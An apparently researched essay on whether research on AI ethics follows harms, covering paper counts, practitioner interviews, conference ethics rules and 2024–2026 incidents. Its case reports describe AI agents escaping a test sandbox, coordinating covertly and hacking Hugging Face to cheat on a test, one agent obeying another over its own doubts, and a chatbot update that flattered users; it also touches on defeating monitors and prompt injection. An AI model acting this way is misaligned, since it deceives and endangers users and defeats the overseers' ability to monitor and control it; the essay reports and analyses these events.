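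In both cases, researchers or reporters uncovered the harm. Defendants in Broward County could not see a racial pattern in their own scores, and ProPublica had to gather the records of thousands of people to find it. Unlike a plane crash, which people notice without a study, these failures became known partly through research. They could still have led to more research, but somebody had to care about the problem before the public knew of it.

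*Gender Shades* provides better evidence about companies. Deborah Raji and Buolamwini later found that the three companies it had tested all released new versions within seven months, cutting their error rates for darker-skinned women by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which it had not tested, still had error rates of 31% and 22.5% for these women. The comparison suggests that bad publicity improves products mainly at the companies it names, though the companies may have differed in other ways. The improvements did not require machine ethics, because a program that guesses gender makes no ethical decisions, however accurate it is.

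Silva's count starts too late to measure the growth around 2016 and 2018. In it, papers focused on race rose from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025 but stayed at 5–7% of ethics papers. More than half of them appeared at the three ethics conferences, and none of the safety papers named Black communities. Silva argues that researchers treat harm to Black people as bias and reserve the word "safety" for other dangers. If so, the amount of research on a harm depends partly on which field researchers assign it to.

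### Data protection law and explainability

Explainability research, which tries to make an AI system's decisions understandable to people, grew while the European Union was introducing its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The European Commission proposed the law in 2012, the EU adopted it in April 2016, and it took effect in May 2018. It requires organizations that make certain fully automated decisions about people to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved", which was hard to get from many of the best AI systems.

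The GDPR influenced some of the research. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell published a paper with the GDPR in its title. They proposed telling people what would have changed a decision, for example that they would have got a loan if they had earned £5,000 more. Wachter and Mittelstadt had argued that the GDPR did not create a right to have individual decisions explained, so even an unclear legal duty can stimulate research.

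But the American defence research agency DARPA announced its own explainable AI programme in August 2016 and started it the next year. DARPA wanted soldiers and intelligence analysts to know when to trust an AI system, and would have needed explanations for that even without a European law. LIME, one of the most widely used methods of explaining an AI system's decisions, appeared in February 2016, before the EU adopted the GDPR but four years after the Commission proposed it.

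The dates are therefore consistent with researchers responding to regulation, to a demanding customer, or to scientific interest in systems that nobody understood. Comparing researchers inside and outside Europe would help only a little in telling these explanations apart, because both groups read the same papers and many companies outside Europe have to obey the GDPR.

In more recent figures, explainability research does not appear to follow incidents. Stanford HAI counted 393 papers on transparency and explainability in 2023 and 405 in 2025, while recorded incidents more than doubled. The GDPR remains the rule that companies most often cite as an influence on their responsible AI practices, at 60% in 2025, but this is evidence about compliance rather than research.

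### Whether researchers study the failures that happen

Comparing topics is a better test of whether research follows harm than comparing totals, because general growth in AI should affect all topics. If research follows harm, researchers should concentrate on the kinds of failure that people report most. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) made this comparison for computer security in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, using about 320 incidents, the topics of 359 papers from four security conferences (260 according to the abstract), and the vulnerability disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. These policies tell outsiders which security flaws to report and sometimes offer a reward.

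The topics of the papers poorly matched those of the incidents. Discrimination and toxic content accounted for 26% of incidents, and misinformation for another 15%. More than half of the papers were about technical attacks on models, and a quarter of the papers from 2020 to 2024 were about model theft and a related attack. Yet model theft and adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a model, each accounted for less than 10% of the incidents.

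Academics also started early. By 2006 they were asking whether machine learning could be secure, and in 2016 they published the first attack that copied a model by sending it many queries. Security researchers often look for attacks before criminals use them, so their work can be a response to expected harm.

Companies generally acted later. In 2018, Tripadvisor's disclosure policy became the first to mention AI, but it told outsiders not to report attacks on the company's AI. In 2023, seven years after the first published model theft attack, Google and Microsoft became the first to ask for reports of model theft. By 2025, only 18% of the companies mentioned AI risks in their policies, and 36% had no public way to report a flaw. 5% accepted reports about problems such as toxic content and misinformation.

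The delay was sometimes short. In 2020, before ChatGPT existed, the project management software company Asana asked for reports of prompt injection (hidden instructions that take over a model). Academics had studied similar attacks only a year earlier.

This supports the claim that most companies wait and weakens the claim that academics do, but both conclusions are tentative. Security conferences favour technical attacks, while journalists write more about offensive chatbots than about stolen models, so the two samples would differ even if researchers cared about every harm equally. Companies may also fix flaws that their disclosure policies do not mention. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has fixed prompt injection flaws although its policy does not mention AI. Revising a policy also takes much less work than research, so a company that is slow to revise its policy may still be early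 to do research.

### The closest count to machine ethics

None of these counts has a category for machine ethics. In Silva's scheme, a paper on how a robot should weigh its duties might fall under the philosophical foundations of AI ethics (313 papers), under training AI systems to behave as intended (398 papers), or outside both fields.

The closest count is of roboethics, the ethics of robots and of the people who make and use them. Tyagi and Bhatnagar (2023) started with 1,405 documents from 2005 to 2021 and judged 567 of them relevant. The number published per year peaked in 2019. Many covered subjects such as robot rights or robots for the elderly, so the literature on machines that make ethical decisions is smaller. Tolmeijer and colleagues' count of 49 papers also suggests this.

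The peak came a year after the Uber crash and the publication of the Moral Machine results, so it could be a response to a failure, to an academic success, or to neither. The AI Incident Database records fewer than 100 incidents for every year before 2022, so the peak is less likely to be a response to the total reported harm. Some researchers may have started calling the same work "AI ethics" after 2019. The roboethics count also ends before the steepest rise in incidents.

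## Interviews, document studies and trials of ethics rules in AI research

Researchers have interviewed people who do ethics work inside technology companies to learn why they do it, which a count of papers cannot show. A conference and a university have also tried requiring AI researchers to think about ethics. Nearly all of this evidence concerns AI ethics rather than machine ethics, because most of the interviewees check products for bias, document them or make them easier to explain.

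### What wins time and money inside companies

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 people at 19 organizations in late 2019. Interviewees most often named catastrophic media attention and the media's declining tolerance for the status quo as incentives. Some deliberately used fear of such coverage, asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, the news organization that had exposed COMPAS, found out about a problem. Legal compliance was another motive.

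Personal conviction mattered too, mostly at the start. Eleven of the 26 did the work in their own time. In several cases a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in a model it was about to release. These cases count against the claim that companies wait for harm, because the volunteers acted before the public saw the product, although the companies did not pay for this early work.

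Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies. Product teams usually liked the idea of ethics, and few interviewees described open hostility, but the teams had launch dates to meet and managers who judged them on revenue or user numbers. Frequent reorganizations (one intern had three bosses in three months) also broke up the working relationships that ethics staff depended on.

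The same intern had looked for evidence that a company would lose more money by leaving a feature alone than by slowing it down to make it safer, but he never saw anyone produce it. The theory of why firms put the work off involves a similar calculation, but here the burden of proof falls entirely on the ethics staff, so the company carries on as before if nobody can estimate the chance of harm.

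Ali and colleagues' interviewees agreed that regulation would make executives take ethics seriously, especially if it came with fines. They also thought it would settle questions they could not. When one of them recommended tools for measuring fairness, engineers asked whether the passing score was 80% or 85%, and he had no answer. Some worried that a uniform law could make things worse, for example by forcing every platform to collect demographic information about its users.

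*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners, dating from 2019 to August 2025. In the earlier studies, companies that tested for fairness at all usually did so because of a public incident or a determined employee. From 2023 onward, more companies had routine tests, specialist jobs and formal policies. Yet more than 120 of the studies, including recent ones, reported that companies gave this work lower priority than other AI development.

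Deng and colleagues list, without ranking them, four things that could persuade companies to do more: making the work easier, long-term profit and reputation, customer demand, and current or expected regulation. Two of the studies they cite, from 2024 and 2025, found that work on explainability gained support once customers visibly asked for it. Another 2025 study, of German practitioners, found that formal requirements for explainability came from regulation, clients, risk management and the companies' own ethics policies, so several motives can operate at once.

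The best evidence for the influence of law comes from comparisons between places and topics. European practitioners were consistently more aware of these issues than practitioners elsewhere, and often credited the GDPR. In all four surveys that asked practitioners to rank their concerns, the top concern was privacy, where the law was also strongest. However, awareness did not always lead to effective action. Studies of finance, recruitment and health care, where privacy and discrimination laws already applied, found that companies often formally required fairness testing without assigning anyone who knew how to do it.

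No single motive comes first in all of these studies. Conviction seems to start the work, and bad press was the most common reason for companies to support it in 2019. Interviewees in 2023 talked more about regulation, but this may reflect the questions as much as any change in companies. Rakova and colleagues asked what made organizations act, while the remarks on regulation that Ali and colleagues report were mostly predictions about what would help.

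### Why interviews can mislead

Ethics staff know which arguments they made and whether they got the money, but they may not know why an executive agreed. If they always warn executives about bad press because they think it works, they will remember bad press as the reason for every success, even when an executive agreed out of fear of a lawsuit.

Executives' accounts can be unreliable too. Ali and colleagues spoke to a director at a large technology company who said he had never needed to consult its fairness team, and that ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was "well-managed". But academics had repeatedly criticized his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

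The samples are also unusual. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. Those who refused may have had worse experiences or stricter employers. Rakova and colleagues found interviewees partly through other interviewees, who probably recommended people with similar views. They also excluded anyone whose job was purely research, so their study provides little evidence about why companies fund research.

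A few studies reduce these problems by returning to the same people instead of comparing two different samples. Deng and colleagues describe one in which the researcher interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023. The practitioners thought people in their field had come to take AI ethics more seriously. But ChatGPT appeared between the interviews and the EU was writing its AI Act, so the study cannot separate the effects of new products, new laws and new fears. Experiments could separate these effects better, but only two of the 161 papers in the review included a controlled experiment.

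### How OpenAI writes about ethics

Documents avoid the problem of faulty memory because surviving copies preserve what a company wrote at the time. For *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) examined 424 articles on OpenAI's website and 180 of its publications, dating from December 2015 to July 2025.

They found that OpenAI rarely used the word "ethics". It appeared in some form in only 16 of the web articles (3.8%), and 11 of those used it once. The article that used it most announced a new chief compliance officer, whose previous job title at Uber happened to include the word. Other terms became much more common, as these yearly counts from the web articles show:

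| Term | 2018 | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Safe or safety | 30 | 27 | 64 | 384 | 687 |
| Risk | 11 | 9 | 45 | 203 | 386 |
| Governance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 18 |

The meaning of "safety" seems to have changed as well. In 2019 it often referred to a set of technical tests for AI systems that learn by trial and error. By 2023 and 2024, OpenAI used it in phrases about risk, security and committees, and by 2025 it often appeared beside words such as "testing". Wilfley and colleagues conclude that "safety" had absorbed other concerns and come to signal compliance, governance and evaluation more than ethics. They argue that this favours technical staff over social scientists and the communities that AI affects.

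About 17% of OpenAI's publications used some form of the word "ethics", more than four times the share of its web articles. People outside OpenAI co-wrote two of the three publications that used it most. OpenAI may therefore have used the word mainly when its readers or co-authors expected it.

Wilfley and colleagues describe OpenAI's language as ethics washing, which usually means exaggerating an interest in ethics to improve a company's reputation. The label fits poorly because OpenAI hardly mentions ethics. A stronger criticism would be that OpenAI uses "safety" to look responsible while leaving out questions of justice, but word counts alone cannot establish this. The yearly totals also do not adjust for how much OpenAI published, so some of the increase may come from there being more text on its website.

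Counting words is a particularly poor way to find work on machine ethics. "Policy" appeared 143 times in OpenAI's web articles in 2017, mostly in its technical sense of a rule by which a program chooses its actions. OpenAI classes its work on teaching chatbots when to refuse a request as safety. One of the ethics workers whom Ali and colleagues interviewed deliberately avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics", and told product teams that she was there to help them make a better product. A company could therefore mention ethics less often even while doing more work on it.

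The sharp rise in "safety" after 2022 could be a response to regulation, because governments were then holding hearings and drafting laws. It could equally be a response to the release of ChatGPT, which gave OpenAI many more users to reassure.

### Compulsory impact statements at NeurIPS

In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering both benefits and harms to society. The organizers cited the growing influence of the field's work. No single accident prompted the rule, but researchers had been documenting harms from AI for several years, and this was part of the background. Authors had to write the statement whether or not anything had gone wrong with their own research.

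For *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. Researchers made some attempt at a statement in about 90% of the papers and in effect opted out in the rest, for example by writing "Not applicable". The organizers allowed opting out for theoretical work, but 75% of the theory papers included a statement.

Most of the statements were short, and the average was 169 words, or about seven sentences. In a separate survey that Ashurst and colleagues cite, the vast majority of authors spent less than two hours on their statements, and nearly half spent less than one.

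The statements also tended to be more positive than negative. Words meaning "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average, against 3.6 for words meaning "negative". About 60% of the statements contained a word meaning "strength", but only 37% contained one meaning "limitation". Ashurst and colleagues admit that this measure is crude, because an author can imply a benefit without using any such word. But other researchers who read a sample of 300 statements also found that some authors mentioned harms only briefly or not at all.

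Authors had little reason to write better impact statements. The official instructions were brief, as *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) notes, and nobody required the statements to meet a particular standard. Most authors also wrote them after finishing the research, when it was too late to change much.

The rule produced a great deal of filler, but a few authors took the task seriously and did real work on ethics. OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3 had the longest statement, at 4,337 words, which discussed misuse, fairness and energy use. Some of the paper's authors had contributed mainly by analysing these problems. In the survey, 16% of authors said they had sought outside help with their statements.

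NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement in 2021 with a checklist, which asked among other things whether authors had discussed possible negative effects. *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (2023) examined papers that had used crowdworkers, people paid to do small tasks online. The share of papers that disclosed pay rose from 12% (4 of 34) in 2020 to 54% (26 of 48) in 2021, after the checklist asked for it. The share that mentioned review by an ethics board, which the checklist also asked about, hardly changed, from 18% to 19%. Authors can quickly look up what they paid even after finishing a study, when it is too late to get an ethics review.

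Other conferences copied the idea in weaker forms. In 2022 the computer vision conference CVPR "strongly encouraged" authors to discuss ethical consequences, according to *Atomist or Holist?* (2022). The NeurIPS checklist still includes a question about harms, but authors can answer no. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a paper on statistical tests, states in its checklist that it discusses positive effects in the introduction and does not address any negative ones. That may be reasonable given its topic, but one example doesn't show how common such answers are.

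Conferences can get nearly everyone to comply with a rule by making it mandatory. Two large conferences on language processing, ACL and EMNLP, now require each paper to have a section on its limitations. *What Limits Us?* (2026) checked 16,067 of their papers from 2022 to 2025 and found that only 95 (0.6%) lacked this section, and 50 of those discussed their limitations elsewhere. Researchers already know how to describe the weaknesses of their methods, but predicting a new algorithm's effects on society is much harder. A conference that required such predictions might just get longer filler.

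### Ethics review as a condition of grants

Stanford University tried a stronger incentive. From 2020, a large AI institute there withheld grant money until researchers had completed an ethics review. The researchers wrote a page or more about their project's risks to society and what they would do about them. At least two academics from different fields then read it and could ask for changes. Stanford's board considered the long-range effects of applying the research. Under American rules, medical review boards, which protect the people who take part in a study, are not supposed to consider those effects.

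*ESR: Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the review board's first year. The board reviewed 41 proposals and asked for revisions to 16, including all six large ones. It eventually supported every proposal.

One team wanted to build AI tutors that would learn to keep students engaged over the long term. The review panel pointed out that such a tutor might learn to focus on the students who were easiest to keep and neglect poorer students, who drop out more often. The researchers promised to test the system with different groups and to work with experts in educational equity. This case comes close to machine ethics because the panel was worried about how the tutor itself would divide its attention between students. It also shows that a review can raise such a problem before the system is built.

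Another team wanted to develop a noninvasive way to measure stress at work. In its first statement, the team acknowledged that oppressive employers might use the technology for surveillance, but promised only in general terms to take privacy seriously. After discussions with the board, the researchers agreed to explain the system's privacy protections in every paper they published about it. The change is modest, since an employer who copied the technology could ignore the papers.

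Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers of the 35 smaller projects and got replies from 23 projects. The review had influenced the design of their research, according to 58% of respondents. In interviews, however, only four of 16 researchers could name a concrete change, and two of these changes were significant. One team reconsidered its main research question and put privacy first. Six other researchers expected the review to affect their projects but were too early in the work to say how.

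All the survey respondents were willing to go through the review again, but 37% of those whom the board had not asked for revisions would do so only if required. A voluntary review would probably have missed these people, who may need it most.

Fear of bad publicity played a part even here. One engineer said the team had spent two hours imagining bad uses of its technology because "We don't want to be embarrassed". In the survey, 73% agreed the review made public criticism of their project less likely. The review therefore gave researchers a reason to worry about their reputations among a few colleagues before any journalist knew of the project.

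These results are probably too favourable. The people who designed the review also wrote the evaluation, though researchers from outside the programme conducted the interviews. The evaluators did not measure applicants' attitudes before the review, and a few applicants said they had applied for the grants partly because of it. There was no comparison group, so some of the projects might have changed anyway. However, in 26 of the 35 smaller projects the board raised issues that the applicants had not mentioned, and this count does not depend on anyone's memory.

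The two rules differed in the work they required as well as in their incentives. A conference can add a question to a form with very little effort, while Stanford needed a panel of academics to read and discuss every proposal. Stanford's review worked only because researchers wanted the institute's money, so, like NIH's rules, it had no power over companies that pay for their own research.

### Whether company money softens the research

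Critics charge that companies fund ethics research to protect their reputations, and that this money steers researchers away from anything that threatens the business. This could happen without dishonesty, since researchers who hope to work with a company again might choose a different problem or phrase a finding more gently.

Ashurst and colleagues found that about a third of NeurIPS papers in 2020 had authors from both universities and companies, and 13% had at least one author from Google. They think industry's incentives are likely to affect many academics, even those no company employs.

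The NeurIPS statements are only a weak test of this. Papers written entirely by company researchers opted out slightly less often than purely academic ones (7% against 11%), but the company figure is based on eight opt-outs among 122 papers. Company researchers could also write a long statement that avoids the most damaging subject.

Ali and colleagues think it is too simple to call all corporate ethics work ethics washing, because staff do sometimes change products by finding allies and persuading managers. But they also found that results were inconsistent and depended on personalities. Their evidence shows that the work can be sincere, but not that companies support it properly.

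The interview studies give some evidence that company money does not simply buy praise, since all three describe companies that neglect ethics despite having co-authors from industry. One of Ali's co-authors worked at Google. Rakova's study had four authors, two of whom worked for Accenture and one for Spotify, and Deng's review had nine, five of them at Microsoft Research. However, none of the studies names the companies that behaved badly, and they mostly recommend better tools, training and management. A researcher with no ties to the industry might have asked more often whether a product should exist at all, though some interviewees did raise this.

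Research that a company discourages may never appear, so published papers cannot show how much is missing. Many of Ali's interviewees mentioned Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote *Gender Shades* and left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Other ethics staff took her departure as a warning.

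None of these studies compared the conclusions of papers on the same question by researchers with and without company funding, which would be a good test. The most plausible version of the charge is that funding influences which topics researchers study, because a company doesn't have to interfere with findings if it pays only for questions whose answers it would accept.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

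In May 2024, Jan Leike resigned as co-leader of OpenAI's team working on how to control superintelligent AI, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, Leike said the team was short of computing power, although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's total. OpenAI then closed the team and said it was integrating the group into its other research. In interviews, ethics staff at other companies made complaints about product launches that were very similar to Leike's.

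In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute about trust rather than resources. In July, the company had revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI, to investigate. Korbak was METR's main technical contact at OpenAI.

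OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had committed a "breach of trust". According to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not say what information was involved.

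The researchers dispute OpenAI's account. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Korbak as writing that OpenAI told him only verbally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and that "talking to METR was my job". He believed he was really fired for spending months warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he talked too much to outside safety organizations, which he took as an accusation of leaking company secrets. He denied leaking any. Wang wrote that the message to the remaining staff was that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups.

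It is unclear from the public evidence who is right, because OpenAI has not described the alleged violations in detail and the researchers say they have nothing in writing. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone could break a confidentiality rule while trying to help a safety investigation.

If the researchers are right, a failure first led OpenAI to let in outside investigators and then made it less tolerant of the staff who worked with them. A company under investigation has good reasons to study what went wrong, but also to control who hears about it. If OpenAI is right, the case is weaker evidence of its attitude to safety research. Even then, employees who do not know which conversations their colleagues lost their jobs over have a reason to tell outside investigators less.

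## Case reports: what AI developers and lawmakers did after failures, 2024 to 2026

Most AI failures get no official response. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) examined 962 incidents from the AI Incident Database and found that only 48 had a recorded response, such as a public acknowledgement by the developer. The database's editors began recording responses in 2023, and since then 5.8% of new incidents have had one.

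Knowing who was responsible for a failure did not seem to lead to a stronger response. When a large technology company had both built and run the system, it often made no formal response, while deepfakes by unknown people led to the strongest demands for new laws. Organizations harmed by AI also seemed to get fuller responses than individual users, though the evidence was tentative. The database does not capture fixes that companies make quietly.

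Two series of failures are exceptions, because companies and lawmakers responded to both at length. People came to harm after confiding in chatbots, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

### Chatbots and teenagers' deaths

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. The public learned of his death that October, when his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company. The same week, Character.AI promised more protection for minors. In December, days after families in Texas filed a second lawsuit, the company announced a separate model for users under 18.

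A judge allowed Garcia's case to proceed in May 2025. In November Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, and in January 2026 it agreed to settle with several families. It had also promised to fund a non-profit to research the safety of AI entertainment, but its biggest change was the restriction on under-18s, the users most likely to sue. A firm might do this if it expected harm to those users to cost it more than it earned from them.

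OpenAI's first major reversal followed user complaints rather than a lawsuit. On 25 April 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made the model flatter people, praise bad ideas and encourage their anger. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The company said it had given users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings more weight in training, which probably weakened the signals that had kept flattery in check. Some of its expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test specifically for flattery, and users in a trial seemed to like the update. OpenAI promised to add such tests.

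Before the failure led OpenAI to test for flattery, researchers had studied it in chatbots and OpenAI had banned it. A 2023 study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, found that people sometimes prefer a flattering answer to a correct one. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, had prohibited flattery since February 2025.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denied responsibility, but on the day of the lawsuit it acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It introduced parental controls a month later. In October it released a new version of its main model, developed with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI reported that the new model behaved as intended in 91%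 of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous one. It also added emotional reliance on the chatbot to its standard tests for future models.

The dates suggest that the lawsuit affected products more than it affected research. In August 2024, before Garcia sued Character.AI, OpenAI had warned that people might come to rely emotionally on ChatGPT's new voice. In March 2025, five months before the Raines sued, it published a four-week trial with MIT of nearly 1,000 people, in which the heaviest users of the chatbot tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. Garcia's case cannot have started OpenAI's interest in the subject, though it may have made this research seem more urgent.

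ChatGPT's parental controls can alert parents if a teenager seems to be in serious danger. This raised a question in machine ethics, because a person or a machine has to decide when safety outweighs privacy. The dilemma is close to that of the robot whose patient refuses her medicine. Trained staff at OpenAI reviewed possible emergencies before the company contacted parents.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law on companion chatbots, SB 243, on 13 October 2025. Its sponsor introduced it in January, three months after Garcia's lawsuit, and Garcia campaigned for it. The law requires companies, among other things, to have a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide, and to remind children every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. Companies can meet the reminder requirement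 with a timer, but the threat of lawsuits gives them a reason to do more than the minimum.

On the same day, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many companion chatbots away from children. By September 2026 OpenAI was backing another California bill, SB 1119, which would require age checks, risk assessments and independent audits for chatbots used by children. In the company's announcement, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) noted that ChatGPT already had some of these protections, including break reminders for teenagers. A company loses little by supporting a rule it already follows, and the rule also binds competitors that do not follow it.

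### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents that were supposed to stay off the internet got onto it, organized themselves through an unauthorized message board, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's. Their main aim was to cheat on the test. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was small.

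This failure was closer to machine ethics than the Uber crash was, because the agents faced an ethical decision and some of them recognized it. Many of them decided badly. One paused after reasoning that it should not do unauthorized harm, then carried on because another agent told it to go ahead. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

The responses came quickly, but they differed in kind:

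| Date in 2026 | Response | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its agents' role and promises a technical report | Promise |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish separate reports | Research |
| 9 September | OpenAI calls for mandatory federal rules | Lobbying |
| 9 September | California's governor signs two laws on AI auditing | Law |
| Mid-September | Anthropic commits to letting outside evaluators work inside the company | Promise |
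| 29 September | Six companies sign a voluntary accord at the White House | Promise |
| By early October | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announces an investigation | Official inquiry |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | Lawsuit |

OpenAI (2026) had outside security advisers check its account of the break-in, and the company promised to support a joint investigation (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Helen Toner, who directs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, still wanted "far more details" so that others could learn from the incident (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*).

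### What OpenAI changed

In response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards, for the latest models it planned to release, and moved staff to security and safety. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. It also isolated its test systems more thoroughly and began requiring automatic monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they used tools in training or tests. If a severe alert comes in, staff are supposed to stop the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

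OpenAI already had much of this technology. It was monitoring many training runs before the break-in, but not the tests in question. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. When OpenAI later gave a model the instructions and software used in ChatGPT, the model's tendency to attack computer systems in the same kind of test fell more than 100-fold. Some OpenAI staff had also noticed agents using the message board in late May, but the warning did not reach the people who needed it. Much of the response applied measures that specialists already knew, as with aviation security after September 11.

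The break-in also affected research on how models make decisions. OpenAI said it was expanding training that rewards models for how they complete a task as well as whether they complete it. Models earn rewards for reporting that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely. OpenAI said it was also building exercises that teach models to distrust unauthorized instructions from other agents and to stay within their permissions. OpenAI calls this work alignment, but part of it fits the definition of machine ethics, because a model must judge whether a possible action is acceptable.

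This is some of the better evidence that a failure can stimulate machine ethics, but OpenAI described most of the work as an acceleration of existing research. It also gave the upcoming release of a more capable model, Astra, as a separate reason for stronger safeguards. No comparable company had Astra without the break-in, so nobody can say how much the break-in and the new model each contributed.

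### What outsiders learned

OpenAI let in three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that they spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. Unlike air crash investigators, who have legal powers to demand evidence, they had only the access that OpenAI agreed to give them.

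In late July, METR urged companies to keep logs of similar incidents and have independent researchers investigate the causes of the worst ones, according to The Decoder. METR says its later work includes testimony to the Senate, a paper on AI systems that cover up misbehavior, and a three-week attempt with Redwood to defeat OpenAI's monitoring, which uncovered several new weaknesses.

Some of this work would probably have happened anyway, since METR had documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies before OpenAI disclosed the break-in. But the failure gave METR access to records that outsiders seldom see. Researchers who already care about a problem may still need a company to give them access, and the theory of firms and their losses leaves out this way that failures can encourage research.

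### September's promises and laws

On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national rules on the most advanced AI, including standard tests, independent assessments and incident reports, and asked Congress to act before it adjourned. *OpenAI pushes for mandatory safety rules after rogue agent incidents*, a Reuters report in The Standard, covered the announcement alongside news that OpenAI's agents had used more than ten other websites for unauthorized communication. Anthropic had just disclosed a fourth case of one of its models hacking outside systems during tests.

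OpenAI also endorsed four California bills, and Newsom signed two of them that day. SB 813 sets up a way to recognize independent organizations that assess AI risks, and AB 1405 regulates AI auditors. Legislators had introduced both bills in February 2025, before the break-in, so they were not written in response to it. California's legislature finishes its session at the end of August in even-numbered years, so governors normally sign bills in September. The break-in may have made the two bills easier to pass, but the legislative calendar partly explains their timing.

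Later that week, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the break-in had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He worried that a more capable group could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. He thought every leading company should act as if the failure had been its own.

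Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators such as METR work inside the company, Nolan reported for Fortune in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026). The evaluators would have desks, badges, company computers and direct access to staff, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). They could publish without Anthropic's editorial control, though the company could remove sensitive information. Infobae notes that the arrangement lets others check what Anthropic does but does not slow the company down. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company would also admit evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

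In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reported in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, which fulfilled at least the first part of its promise. He also described an incentive for companies to improve safety that doesn't depend on an accident. When people take a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Anthropic asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz liked the idea in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, published on thezvi, but pointed out that candidates may cite a practice just to seem a good fit for Anthropic.

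The federal government mostly declined to add legal duties. On 29 September President Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, SpaceXAI and Nvidia) signed a voluntary accord. It has provisions on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

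The accord is only 308 words long, according to an Associated Press report carried by KSL. In that report, Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the FTC, complained that the accord lacked the specific guidelines on testing and transparency in the voluntary commitments companies made under President Biden. The administration's supporters feared binding rules would be worse. Fortune (2026) quoted the investor David Sacks, who thought a federal AI regulator would leave models waiting in long queues for approval and put America at a disadvantage against China.

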